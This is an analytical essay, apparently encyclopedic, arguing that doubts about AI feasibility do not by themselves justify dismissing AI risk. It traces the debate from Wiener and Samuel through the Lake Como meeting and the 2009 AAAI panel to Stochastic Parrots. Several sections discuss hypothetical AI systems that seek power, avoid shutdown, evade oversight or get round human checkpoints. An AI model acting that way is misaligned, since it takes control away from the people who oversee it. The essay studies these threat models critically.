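# Doubts about language models as a reason to dismiss AI risk

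## How doubts about a technology can be used to set aside its risks

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made LLMs famous. Since then, people have argued about whether language models, or any machines, can come to match human intelligence, and whether such machines could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. People often answer the second question with their answer to the first, reasoning that if nobody can build such machines, nobody needs to guard against them.

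Feasibility skepticism is doubt that anyone can build machines of human-level or greater ability, whether at all, by current methods, or soon. Risk dismissal is the conclusion that a danger needs no serious attention or action now. A person can hold either view without the other, and inferring the second from the first requires additional premises that people usually don't state.

### Language models and scaling

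A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. In pre-training, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. An algorithm compares the result with the actual next fragment and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. It repeats this on a large part of the internet, and nobody writes the rules that the network ends up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

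The next stage is post-training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. Many then add software that lets the model search the web, run code and work through a long job in steps, which makes it an AI agent.

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its data and its computing power. The error in predicting text falls in a fairly regular way as all three grow, so developers can estimate from small models how well a bigger one will predict. They can't estimate which skills will come with the lower error, and most of the dispute about scaling is over this. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.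 A critic who predicted that gains from ever larger pre-training runs would stall could therefore be right even while models kept improving through these other methods.

### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

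*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, arguing that human cognition isn't general either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and finds that a system with uneven abilities fails the well-educated-adult standard, however strong its best ones are. So "AGI is far away" can be true under one definition and false under another. Neither answer settles whether a system is dangerous, since a program with no long-term memory might still be very good at breaking into computers.

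Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to extinction because most of the public debate is about extinction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also includes a future in which people survive but AI systems have permanently taken power from them.

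That second outcome is usually called loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for it. An AI system must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Feasibility skepticism concerns only the first condition, the system's abilities.

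### Three doubts and their missing premises

The oldest doubt is that machines cannot think, even in principle. Ada Lovelace wrote in the nineteenth century that the Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In 1950, Alan Turing responded to her objection and to another based on consciousness. People confuse two versions of this doubt.

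Some skeptics argue that machines will never be conscious or truly understand anything. To conclude from this that no action is needed now, they must also assume that only a conscious being can do serious damage. That assumption is hard to defend because the capacities that matter for loss of control, such as planning, deception and evading oversight, can all be defined by a system's outputs and their effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines them this way, without assuming anything about inner experience.

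The other version of the doubt is that machines will never *perform* at a human level. This bears on the danger much more directly, but it is difficult to support. A report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, called superhuman robots probably not even possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the report gave no argument, and asked what evidence could ever show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Even if someone showed that no machine will match people at everything, a skeptic would still need the premise that only a machine that did so would be dangerous. Carlsmith's argument for concern does not use that premise. The systems it describes have to beat the best humans only at *some* tasks that bring power, such as research,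 strategy or persuasion, while also making plans and understanding how power would affect those plans.

Many experts, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, doubt that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. TechSpot reported that 76% of them thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

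Even if the result is correct, it applies to only one paradigm, meaning one basic method of building AI, and doesn't show when the next will arrive. Dismissing the risk therefore requires the premise that no better method will arrive in the period that matters. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), thinks the argument fails at this premise. It also requires the premise that whatever current methods produce short of AGI is harmless enough. A 2022 experiment cited by Swoboda and colleagues is evidence against that premise. Researchers easily repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines, which was not a general intelligence, to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

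One reason given for dismissing AI risk is that superintelligent machines are far off. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This argument assumes that making such machines safe will take less time than remains before they are built. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take. TIME retells another version, from the book *Human Compatible*, in which aliens e-mail humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply.

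The asteroid comparison is imperfect because the asteroid's course is known, and so is the work required. With AI, a skeptic can say that early safety work will be wasted because nobody knows what the eventual machine will look like. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) is a catalogue of such objections by a computer scientist who rejects nearly all of them. He answers this one by pointing to the amount of safety research already published, which shows that people can do the work but not that it will apply to the systems that are eventually built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the problem as a real dilemma, since governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. This is a reasonable argument for choosing early measures carefully, but it falls well short of a reason to ignore the subject.

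### What a lower probability does to the risk

A little arithmetic shows how much work a doubt about feasibility can do. Pick a year, and pick a level of ability at which a system counts as "capable". Then:

> risk by that year = (chance that a capable system exists by then) × (chance of catastrophe, given such a system) + (risk from less capable systems)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a capable system exists. Someone who thinks such a system is 80% likely by the chosen year would put the risk from capable systems at 8%. If a skeptic persuades them that language models are a dead end, and they cut the 80% to 20%, that risk falls to 2%. This large change should affect how much money and effort the problem gets, but a 2% risk remains, and the risk from less capable systems has not fallen.

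Whether a 2% risk is small enough to ignore is a judgement that facts about neural networks cannot settle. Most people would not board an aeroplane with a 2% chance of crashing. Yampolskiy goes further and suggests that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, is enough to refute the skeptic. That argument is too broad, because it would make every imaginable doomsday an emergency.

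Carlsmith did this calculation with sincere estimates instead of invented ones. He started with a 65% chance that building systems of the kind described above becomes possible and affordable by 2070. He then estimated five more steps, each conditional on the ones before: 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe but attractive ones, 65% that some seek power in ways that do enormous damage, 40% that this ends in the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% that such an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. Without the first step, the product is about 8%, so a reader who put feasibility at 20% and kept everything else would get around 1.6%. Carlsmith considered the numbers uncertain (low and high guesses gave anything from 1% to 40%) and raised the total to more than 10% in 2022. He described estimates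 of this form as lower bounds, partly because systems that don't meet the definition might also seek power.

A strong enough doubt can make the product tiny. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of a series of software, hardware and political steps and arrived at 0.4%. With the invented 10% from above, that leaves a risk of 0.04% from such systems. But their "transformative AGI" must do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they say is a much higher bar than superhuman AGI that is expensive to run. Raising the bar for "capable" shrinks the first part of the sum by moving dangerous machines into the last part, which the doubt does not cover. Each extra step also tends to lower the result because, as Carlsmith warns, people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability.

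The skeptics' case is stronger in one respect if capable systems arrive late, because people would have longer to learn how to control them. That may also lower the chance of catastrophe once such a system exists. But the extra time only helps if people use it to prepare, so anyone who cites the long wait as a reason for no action now is advising against the preparation their argument depends on.

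### Other grounds for low concern

Many people who play down the danger argue mainly or entirely on grounds other than feasibility. Three of their arguments are so common that they are easily mistaken for arguments about feasibility.

Some hold that machines will lack harmful motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker and LeCun have argued that evolution produced the urge to dominate, and that AI won't have it unless engineers put it in. This claim is about a machine's propensities, and it can be true however capable the machine is. The standard reply is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. Russell states this as a near certainty, but the argument shows only that a system determined to achieve a fixed goal would have these reasons. It doesn't show how closely real systems will resemble such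 a system.

Others trust engineers to keep control. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, a dangerous superintelligence could only arise if people built it, handed over the resources it needs, automated the economy, gave it access to weapons and then failed to switch it off, and they could decide otherwise at each point. Anyone who argues this way accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible. Swoboda and colleagues regard the decision whether to build it as a serious checkpoint, but they doubt that the later ones would work, because a system that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion would probably get round them.

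Then there is the view that present harms deserve priority. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes as an example of a dismissive mood, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This leaves the sum above untouched. It is a claim about how to spend limited attention, and it depends on the premise that worry about the future crowds out work on biased or intrusive systems now. Swoboda and colleagues found that premise largely unsupported. Their main exhibit is California, where the governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They allow that some trade-offs exist. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they are not disinterested; but the California record is easy to check.)

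### The test

A reader can assess any of these arguments by asking what the person doubts, what they conclude about the danger and about what anyone should do, and whether the doubt or something else supports that conclusion. One way to answer the last question is to imagine that the person became convinced that capable machines are coming soon. If their conclusion would not change, their doubt about feasibility was never what supported it.

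In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. This sounds like feasibility skepticism, but the reasons Mitchell gave were about motives and priorities. Mitchell did not believe that a superintelligent system, if people developed one, would be indifferent to human values, and said that the focus on extinction took attention away from more important things. Both reasons would still apply if superintelligence were known to be a year away.

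## Doubts that answered earlier warnings, from 1960 to 2009

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning in the journal *Science* about machines that learn. Wiener worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had written *Cybernetics*, a 1948 book on control and communication in animals and machines. In September *Science* published a reply by Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a program of the type Wiener used as his main example.

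### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by disputing the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Many people concluded from this belief that humans could always interrupt a machine or change its instructions, and so, Wiener complained, they had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques".

Wiener's answer was mostly about speed. Even if people can, in principle, understand everything a machine does, they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it, and then they can criticize it only after the damage is done. An off switch doesn't help an operator who can't tell when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who cannot stand up because no information comes back from the limbs.

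Speed matters only if the machine is doing something unwanted, and Wiener used games to explain how that could happen. A learning machine can use its past games to adjust how much weight it gives each feature of a position. After enough adjustments, its programmer no longer knows why it plays as it does. Wiener thought that armies might well use such machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. With no real nuclear wars to train on, the machine would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. He also gave the example of a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. He advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really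 want.

Very little of this requires a machine as clever as a person. Wiener thought the brain far superior in the higher areas of logic and expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time. Some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to guess. The machines he worried about would beat people at particular tasks because they were faster and more precise. In one passage that does depend on greater ability, Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together, and that machines would come closer to dominating people as they improved, as the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had foreseen. Proof that human-level machines were a century away would have weakened that passage but not the bottle factory example.

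### Samuel's reply

Samuel's main answer, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He wrote that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it "which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

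This is mainly an argument about motives and control, and Samuel combined it with high hopes for computers. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, collected his forecasts. He expected machines that learn from experience to be common in relatively few years. In twenty years or so, he thought, businessmen might discuss problems with a computer almost as they did with other employees. He also expected programs to instruct one machine to design a second, more powerful one. Samuel thought people would stay in control throughout, because no machine could do any of this until someone had shown it how.

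Samuel argued that programmed machines were safe because they carried out human intentions. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. He dismissed it as infeasible, putting the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

(Burck supported the second part with other people's estimate that copying the brain would cost more than a billion billion dollars. The article's own prices don't give that. Ten billion cells at 5 cents each, with as many as 10,000 connections per cell at 1 cent each, come to about one trillion dollars, which is a million times less.)

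In March 1981, commenting for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an early paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that the gap between computer and brain had narrowed greatly and that computers would soon handle many tasks once thought to belong to people. He still called Wiener's later fear of automation "almost paranoid". Since he had given up much of his doubt about what computers could do without changing his conclusion about danger, that conclusion must have rested mostly on the argument about will and intention.

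In the same comments, Samuel says that Wiener was calm about automation in 1952 because he believed computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. If that is right, Wiener himself, eight years before his warning, is the clearest example in this exchange of someone reasoning that machines are safe because they are limited.

### What the checkers program did

The program described by Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), makes it possible to check the claim that nothing comes out except what someone put in. It chose its moves by looking a few moves ahead and giving each resulting position a score. It then worked backwards from those scores, on the assumption that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. Apart from a separate count of the pieces on each side, the score was a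 weighted sum:

> score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + (weight 16 × feature 16)

Samuel wrote a list of 38 features, each comparing the two sides in some respect, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not tell the program how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have.

The program worked that out by playing. After each move, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the new one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in favour of the earlier position deserved more weight. When a feature was repeatedly the least useful of the 16, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and tried the next one. Samuel ran two versions, Alpha and Beta, against each other. Only Alpha adjusted its weights during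 a game, and if it won, Beta took over its scoring system.

Samuel's program played extremely poorly in the first seven of its 28 test games. By the third group of seven, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was close to a better-than-average player. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them lost that position and later regained it with the opposite sign. Samuel concluded that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who wrote it.

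Samuel had put in the rules, the list of features and the learning procedure, but he couldn't have put in the weights because he didn't know them. In *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, Wiener granted that a programmer builds in the machine's intelligence in one sense. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all of its new habits, he should have beaten it easily, and instead he lost to it fairly consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert and could win again after some instruction and practice, though a year later Burck reported that the machine was beating him consistently. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, credited the case in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) with helping to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

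Samuel's point about motives has held up better. His program never acquired a goal of its own. The learning procedure could not change the rule that having more pieces is good, because that rule defined the task. Samuel said that if someone reversed the rule's sign, the program would play give-away checkers, trying to lose its pieces. Learning would only make it better at that.

This shows that the purpose came from the programmer, as Samuel said. It also illustrates Wiener's fear on a small scale, because one wrong sign is enough to make a learning machine steadily better at the wrong thing. Wiener's war machine and bottle factory have no will either, and they do exactly what someone specified. His warning was that humans might specify the wrong intentions, so Samuel's point that the intentions are human doesn't answer it.

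Samuel could have said that a programmer would notice the mistake and fix it. That is true in checkers, because anybody can see who lost. But Wiener chose examples in which people learn about the mistake only after the bottles have piled up or the missiles have launched. A checkers program can't show how common such cases are.

### Good on the majority of scientists

Samuel's slogan had been going around for years. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Michie at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, recalled often hearing a version of it at computing conferences, that computers never depart from their programs unless they break down. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good also wrote that when Alan Turing published his article on thinking machines in 1950, most scientists "denied the feasibility of intelligent machinery".

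Good thought both attitudes were becoming less convincing. Besides the checkers program, he cited a program that proved theorems in elementary geometry. It had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal by showing that AOB is congruent to BOA, the same triangle with its vertices read in reverse. He thought this proof was better than one the programmers would have come up with.

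His remark about the majority is good evidence that skepticism about feasibility was common around 1950, though it is one participant's recollection and he gave no count. It isn't evidence that these scientists dismissed the risk, because Good did not say that they were responding to a warning or had any view about danger.

Good's essay was not much of a warning either. He imagined people building a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, educating it and asking it to design a better machine, after which there would be "an explosive development in science". People later called this process, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, an intelligence explosion. Good foresaw unemployment and overpopulation, and he wanted a single machine under United Nations control to prevent conflict between rival machines. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be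 well worth it.

### The meeting on Lake Como

By 1972 some of the people building these machines had begun to list dangers themselves. That June, Michie brought ten men together at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives. All of the ten worked on computers or AI except Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, who came as a "lay assessor". The director of the villa wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

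Cordell Green of Stanford, who wrote up the group's discussion, listed several dangers. People could lose control of complex systems they no longer understood, and automatic networks could run cities with no regard for human values. He also listed help for "political megalomaniacs", new techniques for watching and persuading citizens, and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. The group discussed countermeasures, including state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. Its members then signed a joint conclusion that recommended no action, because they thought machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree.

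Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous", since the participants had just spent several days speculating in detail, and suspects that money was part of the reason. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats. He then learned that a government-backed review was about to endanger his funding, and by the time the meeting took place, benefits had roughly equal space. The timing fits Powell's suspicion but is only circumstantial evidence, and money explains the group's behaviour better than Michie's. He went on to ask for £4,000 for a two-year study of the same questions, and tried to hold another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Balfour told him that the others showed rather little support for the study.

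### McCarthy's case for waiting

John McCarthy, whose 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, was the one person at the villa with a worked-out reason for doing nothing yet. He said that it was too early to speculate. But in a memorandum on the state of the field, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that it would ultimately be possible to build machines that could do any intellectual task people can, only faster and more reliably. He regarded intelligence as a mechanism, and believed that people could understand any mechanism and put it on a computer.

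He also thought that people could stop such machines from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain by building an uncontrollable one, even in a war. The main danger he saw was that the "bad guys" would use AI successfully in some conflict. He wrote of the problem of control that there was "little that can or should be done about this now". He thought methods of control should rest on a better understanding of how intelligence works, and that nobody understood it well enough even to say how long the work would take.

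McCarthy's argument is more careful than "it's far away, so don't worry", because he gave a reason to expect early safety work to fail. Later history partly supports him. As Powell notes, researchers largely abandoned the symbolic methods of the 1970s, which relied on explicit facts and rules, in favour of neural networks. A control technique designed for a 1973 logic program might well have been useless for a neural network.

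But McCarthy assumed that people would understand intelligence before they could build it, and developers built language models without that understanding. If they can build a capable system this way, waiting for understanding may mean waiting until after the system exists. McCarthy also claimed that nobody would benefit from an uncontrollable machine, but people can produce one by accident or in a hurry, for example under the cut-throat competition that the group at the villa put on its list while he was there.

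### The poll of 67 computer scientists

At the villa Michie had handed out a questionnaire, one copy for the first day and one for the last. It asked how many years it would take to build machines with roughly the intelligence of an adult, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". According to Powell, he then used the same survey with a larger group, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. (AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collects forecasts about AI, thinks it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.)

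AI Impacts describes the answers about timing as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Michie reported that about half of those who answered the question about takeover considered the risk "negligible", while most of the rest chose "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming". He did not say how many people answered that question. Most respondents expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

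The published results don't show whether the people who called the risk negligible were the ones who thought the machines were far off. Michie put the timing estimates in a graph and the takeover answers in a sentence, without cross-tabulating them.

The totals allow a rough calculation, assuming that everyone answered both questions and that the three groups on timing were about equal. On those assumptions, a third of respondents expected to wait more than 50 years for human-level machines, while half called the risk negligible. Even if everyone in that third called the risk negligible, another sixth of the sample, about 11 people, must have done so while expecting the machines within 50 years. So a belief that the machines were more than 50 years away can account for at most two thirds of the unconcern. It may account for none of it, since the totals would be the same if everyone in that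 third had called the risk substantial. Michie claimed only that the poll sampled subjective opinion.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The best-known skeptics of the period criticized the field of AI itself rather than warnings about it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people rely on kinds of perception and know-how that nobody can reduce to rules for a computer. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, set this book aside along with several other classic critiques. In their view, such critiques concern properties that an AI doesn't need, such as consciousness or a conventional computer architecture, and so leave open whether someone can build one.

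If Dreyfus was right about rules, the programs of 1972 were not going to grow into human-level intelligence. That matters a great deal for predicting when such intelligence will arrive, but much less for Wiener's warning. Dreyfus's argument, like any doubt about a single paradigm, leaves open what other methods or less capable machines might do. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed to maximize production bankrupts its owner, and this requires no machine with human know-how.

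James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, wrote the review that had worried Michie. As Powell describes it, Lighthill wanted to move British funding away from "building robots" and towards biomedical and industrial applications, and was especially critical of Michie's research. He was judging whether the field was delivering what it had promised and who should get money, not whether a successful machine would be safe. If Powell is right about the funding, though, Lighthill's doubts did affect the discussion of danger, because they gave Michie, the researcher most interested in it, a strong reason to talk about benefits instead.

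### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

Decades later, in 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He co-chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and Andrew Ng, who later made the remark about overpopulation on Mars. Nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering.

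AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect that computers would match or surpass human intelligence. AAAI also asked for a report on "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, according to its *Report from the Panel Chairs*.

That August the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. It described overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (the sudden transformation that might follow one) and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these subjects suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

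The interim report barely explains those reasons for comfort. It contains no probabilities, no dates, and no argument that an intelligence explosion couldn't happen. The closest it comes to a reason is a comparison with the biologists of 1975, who had faced a sudden, fast-moving breakthrough. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. This gradual progress was a reason to think there was no emergency in 2009, but a weak basis for reassuring the public about the long term.

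Members still agreed that more research into understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted work on defining an intelligence explosion and estimating how likely one was. The panel was also willing to prepare for a danger before it appeared. The chairs knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI to make smarter computer viruses, but the panel recommended starting on defences "in advance of evidence" of such efforts. It did not explain why the same policy wouldn't suit loss of control, except that it thought loss of control unlikely.

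About five years later Selman gave a talk on how opinion had changed. According to the slides, titled *Intelligence Explosion*, the panel had generally felt that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

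His main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear, after more than 50 years of trying. Researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that some other system would supply a description of the world, and now one could. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman admitted that researchers hadn't predicted this, and that many had moved away from neural networks. He also mentioned that companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale unprecedented in the field.

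All of these are reasons to expect capable machines sooner, not new arguments about whether such machines would be safe. If Selman described his colleagues correctly, much of their calm in 2009 depended on believing that the machines were far away, and they became less calm when the machines seemed closer. Samuel had stayed calm after the same kind of news. Selman was giving his own impression, not survey results, but he had co-chaired the panel and had no obvious motive to make its judgement look less secure. Even those who had changed their minds did not agree on what to do.

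### What the doubters got right

The doubters were right that human-level AI was decades away, and many of the enthusiasts were badly wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Burck found that he still stood by this in 1964, though no program could then play much better than an advanced novice. Good's date of 1978 passed without human-level AI, as did 1992, the date implied by the third of Michie's respondents with the shortest estimates. The 50-year answer implied 2022, but GPT-4, released in 2023, still fell far short of a well-educated adult on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues later built. Samuel kept working on checkers, and his *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes a much better program that still couldn't outplay the masters.

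One kind of puzzle shows how slow progress was. Michie quoted a sentence in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. If the sentence instead ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. A program can only work out who "they" are if it knows something about politics. About forty years later, Selman still listed such puzzles as an open problem, with the example of a large ball that crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam.

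Anyone who said in 1960 or 1972 that there was plenty of time was correct, and McCarthy had a point about the difficulty of designing controls for machines that nobody could yet describe. The dangers were easier to identify. Powell points out that several harms on the Serbelloni list, such as incomprehensible programs and cut-throat competition, did appear, though through methods the group had never considered.

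## The "Stochastic Parrots" authors and the 2023 call for a pause

Critics of language models took their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the harm such models do. It described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major also worked. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led research on AI ethics at Google, and Gebru lost her job there in a dispute over the paper. Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", is not the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

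"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that language models are dangerous partly because they mean nothing by what they write, while their readers assume that they do. People now often call a model a stochastic parrot to suggest instead that it is too stupid to be dangerous.

### Form without meaning

The argument behind the phrase is a year older. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

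> M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller use M for the set of all pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the communicative intent i, which is what the speaker wants to get across or get done. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, which is outside language. A language model is trained only on the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn M from any amount of text, because half of every pair is missing.

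They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do, and A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then an angry bear chases A, who has a few sticks and begs O for a way to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller think that O would give itself away here. They tried the same plea on GPT-2, an OpenAI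 model from 2019, and one of its suggestions was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away.

### The harms in the 2021 paper

In 2021 Bender and colleagues used this argument as part of a case against building ever larger models. They also listed problems unrelated to meaning. They cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person, and pointed out that the people who suffer most from climate change are often the last to benefit from language technology. High costs also shut out poorer researchers.

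The training text was also too large to check. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. A model learns and repeats the prejudices in such text, and its output can end up in the training data of the next model. Large models can also leak personal details they have memorised.

Other harms arise when readers mistake a model's output for something a person wrote and meant. Extremists could fill their recruitment boards with generated conversation. Mistakes in a machine translation are hard to notice when the text is fluent. "Stochastic Parrots" cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

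"Stochastic Parrots" also warned that scientists could waste years on models that pass tests of understanding by using shortcuts. It cited BERT, a Google model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT's score fell to chance when other researchers added mirrored versions of the questions, each with one part negated, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer.

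None of these harms requires a model to understand anything, and some are worse because it doesn't. "Stochastic Parrots" is therefore an odd source to cite when dismissing risk, since it argues at length that limited systems do harm.

### The letter and the reply

Two years later, a different kind of warning cited their paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. It said developers were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the calm AAAI panel of 2009, signed it.

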